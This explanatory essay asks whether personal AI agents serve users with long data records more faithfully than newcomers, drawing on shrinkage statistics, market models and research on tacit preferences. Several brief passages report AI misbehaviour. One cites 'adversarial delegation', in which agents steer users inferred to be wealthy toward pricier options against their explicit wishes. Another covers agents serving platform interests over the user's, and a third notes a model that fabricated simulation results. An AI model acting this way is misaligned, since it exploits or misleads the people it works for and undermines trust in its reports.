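# Do personal AI agents represent people with more personal data more faithfully?

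## The question and the terms it needs

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person, using information about that person. It might answer an email, order groceries or buy a plane ticket. People seldom spell out everything they want, so the agent has to infer the rest, and it has much more information about some people than others. Someone who has used the same assistant daily for two years, with email and calendar connected, has given it a long record to draw on, while someone who signed up this morning has given it almost nothing. It seems natural to expect the long-time user to get the more faithful agent. If so, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people actually want) is better for some people than for others.

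### A cheap flight

Suppose a traveller tells her agent to buy the cheapest flight from Boston to Lisbon next Friday. The agent buys a $410 ticket with a fourteen-hour overnight layover. Another ticket, for $455, has a two-hour layover, and she would gladly have paid the difference.

The agent did what she told it to do. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law article, Kolt (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern, in which people leave something they care about out of the objective and the system finds a solution that sets the missing thing to an extreme value. Here, she made price the objective and left out time.

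To choose better, the agent needed to know roughly how much she would pay to avoid an hour in an airport. The more expensive ticket saves twelve hours for $45, or $3.75 an hour, so the cheap ticket was a mistake if she would pay more than that. Knowing that she dislikes layovers would not have been enough, since nearly everyone does. The same issue arises in *AcCoRD* (2026), a travel benchmark for AI agents with simulated users, where one traveller wants a business-class upgrade for under $150 but will settle for $200. When no option meets a first wish like that, *AcCoRD* adds a decoy that satisfies all the traveller's other preferences but does not meet the fallback, so that an agent that never finds out about the fallback cannot pick the right option by coincidence.

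Whether a long record would have supplied the rate depends on what is in it. If she had twice paid $100 extra to skip a long wait, the agent could have worked out roughly where she stands. But if the short connection was the cheapest ticket on all her earlier trips, she never had to make the trade-off, and fifty bookings can't show how she would make it. If her employer paid, the bookings mostly reflect the employer's travel policy. A person with no record at all can tell the agent more that is useful for this errand in one sentence than it could learn from those fifty bookings. In *UserBench* (2025), another simulated test, an assistant asks a budget-minded traveller about layovers, and the traveller replies that long ones make them restless and that they would pay more for a shorter journey.

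Human travel agents rely on clients' history, though they tend to ask for it in conversation. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed nine travel agents and eight travellers. One travel agent always asks new clients about a memorable experience from a past trip. When some clients described a dinner in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them. The interviews also show that a log of past destinations can mislead. It would look the same for two travellers who were returning to cities they had already visited, even though one wanted to go back to the old places and reminisce and the other wanted to avoid every area she had already seen.

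### Principals, fidelity and data

Lawyers and economists call the person an agent acts for the *principal*, and the term applies easily to software agents too. Under the Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of American common law that Kolt draws on, a human agent must "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done", and must sometimes ask the principal. Most lawyers do not think a computer program can be an agent in this legal sense, and Kolt uses the doctrine only to think about the problem. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that negotiate for people, turns five of the legal duties, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within one's authority, into behavior an experimenter can check in a log.

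*Fidelity* means how closely an agent's choices match those its principal would make or, on reflection, endorse. This is narrower than being a good agent. An agent can be very competent at a task and still serve the person badly. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 language models the same tasks with different simulated users, each following a card of needs and habits that the model never saw. It scored the task and the user's needs separately, and models that did well on the task did not necessarily satisfy the user's needs.

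An agent can also be unfaithful to a person it understands well. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), an economics paper on taxation when AI agents act for people, calls delegation faithful when the agent is right about the person's welfare (Û = U) and productivity (θ̂ = θ) and puts no weight on any independent objective (b ≡ 0). So an agent can fail by misreading the person, or by trading their wishes against a platform's interests. More personal data should help with the first problem but could make the second worse. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for an agent that recommends more expensive options to people it infers to be wealthy, even when they have explicitly asked it not to. The agent needs good data about its user to do this.

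A user is *data-rich* if an agent holds a lot of personal information about them that is relevant to its task, and *data-poor* if it holds little. Someone whose agent has ten years of their emails about kitchen renovations is still data-poor when the agent books them a flight. Many people will be data-rich for groceries and data-poor for almost everything else.

### Three standards of fidelity

An agent's fidelity can be judged by three standards, which can differ from one another: what the principal would choose, what they would endorse on reflection, and what they have done before. The first two come from the definition of fidelity, and the third is what researchers find easiest to measure.

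*Matching past behaviour* means making choices that resemble the person's earlier ones. Researchers can easily test this by hiding part of someone's history and checking whether the agent reproduces it. *Predicting the next choice* means identifying what the person would pick now, from the options on offer, if they ran the errand themselves. *Serving reflective endorsement* means choosing what they would approve of after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view. Researchers can't observe this approval directly, so they have to ask people or wait to see what they regret.

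Suppose the same traveller has a longer history. As a student she always bought the cheapest ticket, even if it meant waiting overnight. Now she has a salary, and when she books for herself, usually late at night, she chooses the 6 a.m. nonstop because it costs $40 less than the one at noon. Then she sleeps badly, loses the day, and tells her friends she will never do it again. An agent that matches most of her past choices buys the $410 ticket with the night in an airport. An agent that predicts her next choice buys the 6 a.m. nonstop. On reflection, she would endorse the noon flight, which she has never bought.

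The full list of her bookings is enough for the matching agent but misleading for the others. Her last few bookings and the news of her job are enough to predict what she will do next. Only her complaints to friends are evidence for the noon flight, and an agent might not have access to them or might take them for ordinary grumbling.

Reflective endorsement is the most attractive standard and the riskiest to act on. If an agent overrides what a user would click on in favour of what it predicts she would endorse, and the prediction is wrong, it has imposed its own choice about how to use her money. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalised alignment as adapting a language model's outputs to an individual user. It does not claim that the user would reflectively endorse the result, least of all when the system learns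 from implicit cues, such as patterns in her prompts, rather than from what she deliberately tells it.

Sometimes a person has not yet formed a preference that an agent could represent faithfully. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people often construct their preferences while choosing, so an agent cannot simply retrieve them by asking the right question. One traveller told Sun and colleagues in an interview, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Other preferences are firm but tacit, meaning that the person cannot fully put them into words.

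### Where an agent's knowledge of a person comes from

By late 2026 personal agents were ordinary consumer products. Le Fil IA's *Meilleurs agents IA personnels en 2026* (2026) reports a November ranking led by Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, two open-source programs that people can run on their own machines. Google's Gemini Spark, OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and Perplexity's Personal Computer ranked below them. That same month, Google was rolling out a mode in which Gemini phones businesses and completes purchases, according to Newsroom America. Some people build their own tools, such as a consultant in Bengaluru who, according to Mithun MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands*, is making an OpenClaw module to track the groceries he forgets and throws away.

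These systems get information about their principals from several sources, and the most obvious is instructions. Some instructions apply to one errand ("the cheapest flight"). Others are permanent and are kept in account settings or in a text file that sets out the agent's values and what it must not do without asking. Instructions are the clearest source, but people do not like writing them. The travel agents interviewed by Sun and colleagues send out intake forms and find that clients ignore them or leave them incomplete.

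Agents fill part of the gap by remembering conversations. Hermes Agent keeps two memory files and a searchable history of earlier sessions. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the later design, in which a background process reads many past chats and keeps a running summary of the user.

Connected accounts can also make a new user fairly data-rich within minutes. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* gives the example of someone who asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches the person's email for the booking and looks at flight times, past restaurant reservations and saved places. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* adds the user's location and websites where they are signed in.

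Behaviour logs record things people do without intending to communicate, such as purchases, clicks and corrections to a draft. Sampson and Bogen explain in *It's (Getting) Personal* (2025) that developers often use a separate model to compress this behaviour into a profile, a string of numbers that the user can hardly inspect, let alone correct.

Everything else comes from other people. A language model learns from its training text what travellers usually want, and the profiling methods that Sampson and Bogen describe also map similarities and differences across users. A system's *prior* is what it assumes about a person before it has seen any of that person's own data. For a new user, the prior supplies nearly everything beyond the instruction itself. Kirk and colleagues compare a model with shared defaults to an off-the-shelf suit, which may fit well, especially on people of average build.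 Similarly, a person with little data but common tastes may get excellent service. The concern is *atypical* users, whose preferences lie far from what the prior assumes, when they have no record to correct it.

### More data and better data

At least three other properties of a person's data matter as much as its amount, which can be measured in messages or months.

Recency is the clearest of these. OpenAI acknowledges that its saved memories tended to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. In one of its examples, a user at home in California asks for takeaway food and gets a list of places open at 5 a.m. in Singapore, where the user had once been. With no memory, the assistant could at least have asked where the user was.

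Relevance is harder for a system to judge. MediaPost reports that Google's researchers acknowledge "tunnel vision", in which the model relies too heavily on a personal inference where it does not belong. In their example, a user's known love of coffee shops intrudes on a request to plan a trip to Australia. This is one form of *over-personalization*, the use of what is known about a person where it is irrelevant, repetitive, intrusive or flattering, so it can affect only users the system has information about.

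An agent's picture of a person can be inaccurate even when every item in the record is true. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that hundreds of photographs of someone at a golf course might lead the model to assume that the person loves golf. The person in the example does not care for golf and is there because they love their son. Each further photograph makes the wrong conclusion look better supported, so a larger record does harm here. One short remark ("I don't like golf") corrects the mistake.

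Even a recent, relevant and accurate fact helps only if the agent uses it correctly. In a case from *CLEAT* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions, a simulated traveller said they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied the remark into a search, which was malformed. After training, the agent found an itinerary on a single airline.

### Four claims that can be tested separately

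The worry that personal agents will serve data-rich people better rests on a chain of claims, and the chain can break at any link.

The first claim to test is that fidelity rises with data. A clean test is to give an agent more or less of one person's record and compare its choices with that person's own. Comparing heavy users with light users gives much weaker evidence, because heavy users may be more predictable or may have become better at giving instructions. More personal data doesn't always help much. In *Beyond expert users*, agents improved only minimally when given a user's rating history, but improved a good deal when given full catalogue descriptions of the items under discussion.

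If fidelity does rise with more personal data, we still need to know whether the rise is large enough to matter and how soon it levels off. A newcomer can catch up in an afternoon if the first ten facts about a person bring most of the benefit, but not if the benefit keeps growing for years. A fair comparison also lets the agent of a person with little data ask questions, though asking doesn't fully replace having the data. In the same study, every model did well when it had the user's full preferences from the start, and none got back to that level through conversation.

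It also has to be true that some people have far more usable data than others. This depends on their habits, whether they are willing to connect an email account, and whether their plan includes memory features. The people with the least data may also be the ones who need it most. Kirk and colleagues note that minoritised communities may need more personalisation because the defaults suit them less well, and so could have to do more of the work of adapting the system.

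Finally, the gap has to change what happens to people. Google designed Gemini Spark to ask for the user's review and confirmation before it makes a purchase, so a traveller who reads the details will notice a fourteen-hour wait and lose only a minute or two. An agent that negotiates a price or a contract for her may never show her the better deal it failed to get. In such negotiations, differences in fidelity could contribute to what some researchers call agentic inequality, in which people with better agents get better terms.

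## What statistical theory predicts for people with little data

Statisticians have a standard model for estimating many things at once when they have more data on some than on others. They built it for problems such as rating hospitals and schools, and it fits personal agents well. It predicts that more data improves fidelity on average, but that how much a person differs from the average person can matter more than how much data the agent has about them.

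### A model of one preference

θ (theta) is the distance between a person's preference, such as how much a traveller would pay to avoid an hour in transit, and the population mean. An average person has θ = 0. The variance τ² (tau squared) is the average squared distance from the mean. If τ² is small, nearly everyone has about the same preference.

The agent observes n signals, such as bookings or remarks, but not θ itself. Each signal equals θ plus a random error, because people book in a hurry and say things loosely. The error has variance σ². When the agent averages the n signals, the errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average's error falls to σ²/n.

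The agent will usually get a better estimate by pulling this average toward the population mean, and by pulling harder when it has fewer signals. This is called *shrinkage*. It helps because when an agent has only two signals and they suggest a very unusual person, part of the unusualness is probably noise.

To find the right amount, suppose the agent multiplies the average signal by a number c between 0 and 1. Shrinking makes people look more ordinary than they are, which adds (1 − c)²τ² to the expected squared error. The remaining noise adds c²σ²/n. The total is smallest when c = nτ²/(σ² + nτ²). With B standing for 1 − c, the agent's estimate is (1 − B) times the average signal, where

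B = σ²/(σ² + nτ²).

B is the weight on the prior. With no signals, B is 1 and the agent treats the person as average. As the number of signals n grows, B approaches 0 and the estimate depends more on the person's own data. In *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of these methods for economists, Hull and Kolesár (2026) show that even if preferences don't follow a bell curve, the formula gives the best estimate that is a straight-line function of the average signal, as long as the means and variances are right.

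### Typical and atypical people

Suppose τ² = 1 and σ² = 4. The error in a single signal is then typically twice as large as a person's difference from the average, so one booking is weak evidence. The expected squared error is Bτ² across the whole population and B²θ² + (1 − B)²σ²/n for a person with a particular θ.

| Signals (n) | Weight on the prior (B) | Error, averaged over everyone | Error, exactly average user | Error, user two units from the mean |
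|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On average, data help a great deal. But a new user with exactly average preferences has an error of 0 without any data, because the prior matches their preferences, while a user two units from the mean still has an error of 0.32 after 16 signals. Any new user within 0.57 units of the mean also has an error below 0.32. If preferences follow a bell curve, that is about 43% of new users.

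For an exactly average user, the first few signals make the estimate worse, because the initial guess was already correct and the signals only add noise. The error peaks at 0.25 with four signals and then declines. For the user two units away from average, the first 16 signals reduce the error from 4 to 0.32. A long record therefore helps most for people the prior gets wrong, and differences in data produce large differences in fidelity mainly among them.

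Fidelity concerns choices, so squared error doesn't measure it directly. Suppose the average traveller would pay $20 to avoid an hour in transit, and one unit is $10. A traveller two units above the mean would pay $40, so she would want a nonstop flight that saves two hours for an extra $60, or $30 an hour. With no data, her agent uses the $20 average and never buys the nonstop. With two signals, its estimate averages about $27. If the errors follow a bell curve, it then buys the nonstop about a quarter of the time, compared with 93% of the time with 16 signals. An average traveller would rather keep the $60, so an agent with no data on him makes the right choice every time.

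### Who loses from shrinkage

Shrinkage lowers the average error, but it makes the agent less accurate for some people. Hull and Kolesár show that, in the notation used here, shrinkage increases the error for anyone more than √(2 + σ²/(nτ²)) standard deviations from the mean. With two signals, this limit is 2. A person's own data are then so noisy that even quite unusual people gain from shrinkage, and the user two units away has the same error with or without it. With 16 signals, the limit falls to 1.5, and about 13% of a bell-curve population lies beyond it. The two-unit user has an error of 0.32 with shrinkage and would have 0.25 without it. With 100 signals, the limit is lower still, but the increase in error is negligible.

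Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, give a real example of the same trade. They take ten New York hospitals, each rated on about 550 heart bypass operations in 1992, and pull every rating 69% of the way toward the state average. The top hospital's rating drops from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total error falls from 10 to about 4.5, but the error is not guaranteed to fall for each hospital, and the top hospital may really have been as good as its original rating. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would agree to trade off errors among themselves, with each hospital's error weighted equally.

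Users of a personal agent are in a similar position. Hull and Kolesár point out that many machine learning methods also shrink their estimates, and that developers typically choose how much to shrink them by checking average accuracy on new data. A developer who does this accepts large errors for a few unusual people in exchange for slightly better accuracy for many others.

### Why the returns diminish

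Precision, the reciprocal of the error variance, starts at 1/τ² and increases by 1/σ² with every signal. The error is the reciprocal of that sum, so each signal reduces it by less than the one before. In the example, the first signal cuts the average error from 1 to 0.8. The seventeenth cuts it from 0.200 to 0.190, and the hundred-and-first cuts it by less than 0.0004.

The error falls to half its initial value after σ²/τ² signals, which is four in the example. If people differed less, with τ² = 0.25, the initial error would be smaller, but halving it would take 16 signals. The prior is therefore least accurate when people differ most, but the error also halves after the fewest signals in that case, at least if the signals are no noisier. How quickly the error levels off for real people has to be measured in experiments.

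These predictions apply to one preference at a time. An agent's estimate of each preference improves quickly at first and then levels off, but someone who uses an agent for years keeps giving it new preferences to learn, so the total benefit of a long record can keep growing. This is one reason an agent might learn a newcomer's flight preferences in an afternoon as well as it knows a long-time user's, yet still represent the newcomer much less faithfully overall.

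### When more data do not help

The model assumes that errors are random and cancel out. If every signal is off in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the error. Suppose a company's travel policy makes each booking look one unit thriftier than the employee is, and the agent doesn't account for this. Across a population of such employees, the average error falls from 1 with no data to 0.75 with four bookings, then climbs back to 0.96 with a hundred, because the extra bookings make the agent put more weight on a biased average.

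A change of taste has the same effect. Suppose someone was one unit above the mean for a hundred signals and is now one unit below it. Her agent still estimates that she is about 0.96 units above the mean, so its expected squared error is about 3.9. For a newcomer with the same current tastes, the error would be 1. If the agent weighs old and new signals equally, it will need another hundred signals to bring its estimate back to the mean.

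Signals from the wrong domain can be worse than none. If thriftiness about groceries is unrelated to thriftiness about flights, an agent that ignores grocery signals when predicting flight choices is at n = 0 for flights. An agent that treats a hundred grocery signals as flight signals has an average error of 1.96, almost twice the error it would have with no signals.

In each of these cases, the damage grows as B falls, so people with short records have some protection. Their agents rely mostly on the prior and have less bad evidence to make them overconfident.

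### Agents that fail to use what they have

The formula also assumes that the agent combines its evidence correctly, which language models don't always do. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user, who then revealed the right answer. There were 624 possible users, each with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers compared the models with an ideal assistant that followed Bayes' rule, which determines how far evidence should shift a belief. The shrinkage formula can also be derived from this rule.

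The ideal assistant improved with each of five rounds. The language models often stopped improving after the first, and extending the test to 30 rounds did not help. These were older models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini. Part of the problem was how they used what they had learned. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences, then computed the best flight from those ratings. The computed choices were generally better than the models' own recommendations, and the two matched less than half the time.

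Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found that training narrowed the gap on the same task. An untrained model matched the ideal assistant's choice about as often as chance. A model trained on the user's true choices matched it 69% of the time, and one trained to imitate the ideal assistant's guesses, including its early mistakes, matched it 84% of the time. The internal states of the model trained on true choices contained more information about the user than its recommendations reflected.

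Newer models update their beliefs much better if they can reason before they answer. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that models given the conversation so far in their prompt often held beliefs that contradicted it, and so used an external procedure to do the updating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) suggests that modern reasoning models may no longer need such a procedure. In its tests, models had to identify invented proteins from a series of measurements. They fell far short of the ideal without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B matched it on simple problems when it could reason. On hard problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it could not run, but it matched the ideal once it could execute code.

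That benefits people with long records, whose data are now less likely to be wasted. But the protein test gave each model the correct prior and the exact probability of every measurement. An agent working from someone's booking history has neither, so it can calculate perfectly and still start from the wrong assumptions. In an experiment with biased coins, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models updated roughly as they should, and that their remaining errors came mainly from bad priors. Enough flips corrected these, but a person with little data doesn't provide enough evidence to do the same.

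### A prior learned from heavy users

The worked example gave the agent a prior with the correct mean. In practice, a developer has to learn the prior from the records it holds, most of which come from heavy users.

Suppose half of an agent's users leave 100 signals each and the other half leave two. People vary within each group as before, but the light users' average is one unit higher than the heavy users'. If the developer pools all the signals, 100 of every 102 come from heavy users, so the prior is centred almost exactly on the heavy users' average. The light users' average error is then 1.09, compared with 0.67 if the prior were centred on people like them. For a newcomer who resembles the light users, the error is 1.96 instead of 1.

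The developer could count each person once, which would put the prior halfway between the two groups. The light users' error would fall from 1.09 to 0.78, and the heavy users' would rise from 0.0385 to 0.0388. Heavy users barely need a prior, so one that suits them reduces their error very little while adding much more to the light users' error.

*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) studies a real case with this structure, using economists' estimates of how likely poor children in small US neighborhoods are to become well-off adults. Neighborhoods with few poor Black families have little data about poor Black children, and also tend to offer those children better prospects. Standard shrinkage pulls the noisy estimates for these neighborhoods toward a common mean that is too low for them. For a few of the measures Chen examined, choosing neighborhoods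 by the shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by the raw ones.

Chen's remedy lets the shrinkage target depend on how much data a case has. In simulations with 15 measures of mobility, this captured over 90% of the possible gain in accuracy. Standard shrinkage captured 70% on average, and as little as 40% for some measures. A developer could do the same by learning a separate prior for users with little data, since the mean across many such users can be accurate even when each has only a few records.

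Without a correction like this, shrinkage may not even improve accuracy on average. *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models* (2023) notes that standard shrinkage may not beat using the raw data when some cases are noisier than others. Hull and Kolesár rule this out when the cases far from the mean are not also the ones with the noisiest data. Personal agents could easily fail to meet that condition. If an agent's defaults don't suit unusual people, those people may use it less and leave short records, and then the next version of the prior will reflect them even less.

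*Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) warns that a statistician who picks a shrinkage target from the data at hand, without reliable outside knowledge, will probably make larger errors than one who doesn't shrink at all. An agent would do something similar if it tried to make up for having little data by guessing a newcomer's type from the first few signals and shrinking its estimates toward that type, for example by treating someone who books a hostel as a backpacker.

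### Competition between providers that personalize

So far, the agent's goal has been to represent the person accurately, but a company may have other aims, such as selling its own products. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether users could still get good service if such companies compete for them.

In the model, each provider first commits to a rule for how its AI will converse. Each user then picks the provider that serves her best, talks to its AI and takes an action, such as booking a flight. Providers care about which actions users take. A provider can use a different rule for each user in the personalized version, but must use one rule for everybody in the anonymous version, as with an AI model that anyone can download.

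The main result depends on a condition called Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts. First, each provider's interests must be a sum of separate stakes in individual users, so that what it wants one user to do doesn't depend on what another does. Second, each user's interests must be a mix of the providers' stakes in her, with no negative weights. No single provider has to share all her interests. If she cares about price and speed, it is enough that one provider profits when she books cheap flights and another when she books fast ones.

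Under this condition, personalization guarantees that in any equilibrium, every user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the relevant providers share. An equilibrium is a situation where no provider can gain by changing only its own rules. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose a user does worse. Then either provider could offer her the rule that is ideal for her, and she would switch to it. In equilibrium, neither provider gains by making this offer, so it would make her bookings neither cheaper nor faster. But she cares only about price and speed, so the ideal rule would not be better for her, which contradicts the assumption.

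The guarantee can disappear when models are anonymous. Collina and colleagues construct a market with two providers and two users who have identical interests. Each provider wants to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Any rule applies to both users, so each provider prefers to reveal nothing, and both users get almost no benefit from AI systems that have the answer.

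This argument for personalization assumes that providers know what each user wants. They may lack some of her private information, which she can reveal in conversation, but they never have to estimate her preferences. The proof depends on a provider being able to offer the rule that is ideal for *her*. Competition can give a provider a reason to serve a new user well, but the provider can only offer the rule that would be ideal for its estimate of her, which comes mostly from its prior. If all providers have similar priors, they make similar mistakes about an atypical new user, and she has nothing better to switch to.

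Asking a user who she is helps only partly. Collina and colleagues recover a guarantee for anonymous models by having a provider ask, in the first round of conversation, which user it is talking to, and the user has no reason to lie. This requires a stronger condition, that the providers' interests are mixes of the users' interests. The provider must also already have the best rule for each possible answer, so it can identify a known type of user by asking but learns nothing about an unfamiliar one.

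The guarantee can also be weaker for some users than for others, even when providers know them all perfectly. When the first part of the condition holds only approximately, a user's possible shortfall includes a term that grows as providers put less weight on what she does, doubling when that weight halves. Companies might well care less about people who seldom use their products. Collina and colleagues also consider a new user with arbitrary preferences who enters the market. In the personalized game, existing users keep their guarantees, but the newcomer gets none.

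Some people may fit the condition poorly. Collina and colleagues tested it on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixes of several models approximated the groups' answers better than any single model, but within each demographic category the hardest groups to fit had errors 5 to 20% above the average. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were the hardest to fit. The test used each group's actual answers, so it provides little evidence about individuals whose preferences a provider has yet to learn.

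Long records create a further difficulty that the model leaves out. The proof requires every provider whose stake forms part of a user's interests to be able to make her the ideal offer. But if she has used one company's assistant for years, its rivals have little data about her and can't match what that company knows. The company can therefore serve her somewhat worse than it could and still keep her. If she could take her record with her, the rivals could make a competitive offer.

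## Tacit knowledge and experiments on telling or showing an agent what you want

A short record matters mainly because new users find it hard to tell their agents everything they want. If the traveller could fully describe how she feels about layovers and early starts, her agent would know as much as one that had watched her travel for years. People find this hard for several reasons, and a long record makes up for some of them much better than for others.

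### Knowing more than one can tell

In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argues that we know some things we cannot tell. Someone who rides a bicycle perfectly well may have no idea, or a completely wrong idea, how she keeps her balance. People can also pick an acquaintance out of a crowd, but any description they give will usually fit millions of others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

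Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A person who recognizes a face attends to the whole face and relies on its features without attending to them. If she shifts her attention to the features, they look different and she may stop seeing the face as a whole, much as a word can seem to lose its meaning when someone repeats it many times.

Many tastes probably work like this. A traveller might see at once from photographs which of two hotels is right for her, but be able to say only that it looks nicer. Her agent can learn from her choice, but Polanyi also says that a learner who is shown examples still has to work out what they have in common. Ten hotels she liked might reflect a taste for old buildings, small hotels or quiet streets, and the agent has to guess which of these will matter in the next city.

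In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins thinks that people leave a lot unsaid for more ordinary reasons. He calls knowledge *relational* if someone could state it but hasn't, perhaps because it is a secret or because they don't realise what the listener needs to know. *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, and in principle scientists could spell it out. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, such as the shared understanding in a martial art that beating an opponent with a baseball bat would not count as winning. Collins sees no way to make collective knowledge fully explicit by building on what we know now.

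The traveller's silence about layovers was relational. It didn't occur to her that the agent needed to be told, and a single question would have brought out her preference. Such gaps are common in written instructions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI system should behave, written by people in 75 countries, in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. The descriptions averaged 40 words, and only 30 people (2%) asked for privacy. Presumably far more of them care about privacy but weren't thinking about it when they wrote.

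What people did write was often ambiguous. About 49% asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert consensus, and some meant a willingness to state unpopular views. An agent that reads "be truthful" can't tell which the person wants, and the person may not realise there is anything to clarify.

### Mistaken reasons

People can also be wrong about why they choose what they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

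In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

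Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the process behind such responses, and instead explain them by working out what would plausibly have caused them. In one of their experiments, students read a distressing scene from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Those who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the effect that the readers reported, so an outsider could have guessed the content of their reports.

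If this were true of people's reasons in general, an agent that asked a new user why she likes something would mostly learn what it already assumed about everyone. But Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, argues that the experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, while introspection should be judged by whether they know the decision process itself.

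More recent experiments found much better self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants chose between homes to rent, or between films, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. When asked to predict the correlation for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

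The researchers also paid other people to estimate a participant's weights from their choices. The participants' own reports were more accurate, even though the participants weren't paid for accuracy, and explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights the researchers had estimated statistically. So people could report something about themselves that human observers couldn't work out from their choices. A program can also estimate the weights statistically, but only if it has enough choices, so self-reports are most valuable for people with short records.

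This evidence also has limits. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which people rarely do when they shop. The accuracy of participants' reports ranged from perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves, predicted accuracy, so an agent can't easily tell whose reports to trust.

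The domain also matters. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of school choice, compared the weights that parents thought they gave to a school's attributes with the weights their choices implied. Using the stated weights instead of the implied ones would have changed 16% of 2,828 choices, so an agent that followed these parents' stated priorities would have picked a different school in those cases.

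Concrete requests seem to be more informative than general priorities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 1,396 people reported how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Their stated priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to length, but people who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave it less weight. Still, adding personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points.

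### Preferences that depend on the question

Sometimes there is no settled preference for a person to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which the way researchers asked a question changed people's answers. One of them took place in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered two bets:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
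- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. When the gamblers had to choose one, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher.

Two economists ran a study designed to discredit this finding, with better incentives and other controls, but the pattern persisted. Later researchers eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when asked about price, but give more weight to the chances of winning when they choose. He concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

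The same could happen to the traveller. One agent might ask how much she would pay to avoid an hour in an airport, and another might ask her to choose between two tickets. They could infer different rates even though she answered both honestly. Asking the same kind of question a hundred more times would not show which rate is right, because averaging does not remove an error that every answer shares.

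### What leaves a trace in behaviour

Tastes of the kind Polanyi describes show clearly in people's choices. But the record contains only the choices, so the agent still has to work out which features mattered. A long and varied record should help most with this. If the traveller has also stayed in a large old hotel and disliked it, her agent can rule out one explanation of why she liked the other ten.

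Relational knowledge leaves a trace in someone's data only if the relevant trade-off has already come up, but an agent can often learn it by asking. A secret may leave no usable trace. For example, someone who avoids a city because an ex-husband lives there has the same booking history as someone who never had a reason to go.

Collective knowledge shows in the behaviour of many people. A language model has probably picked up a lot about what counts as a rude email or an acceptable wedding present, so a new user benefits immediately. The unwritten rules of her own family or office are much less likely to be in the model's training data, so her agent would need her messages to learn them.

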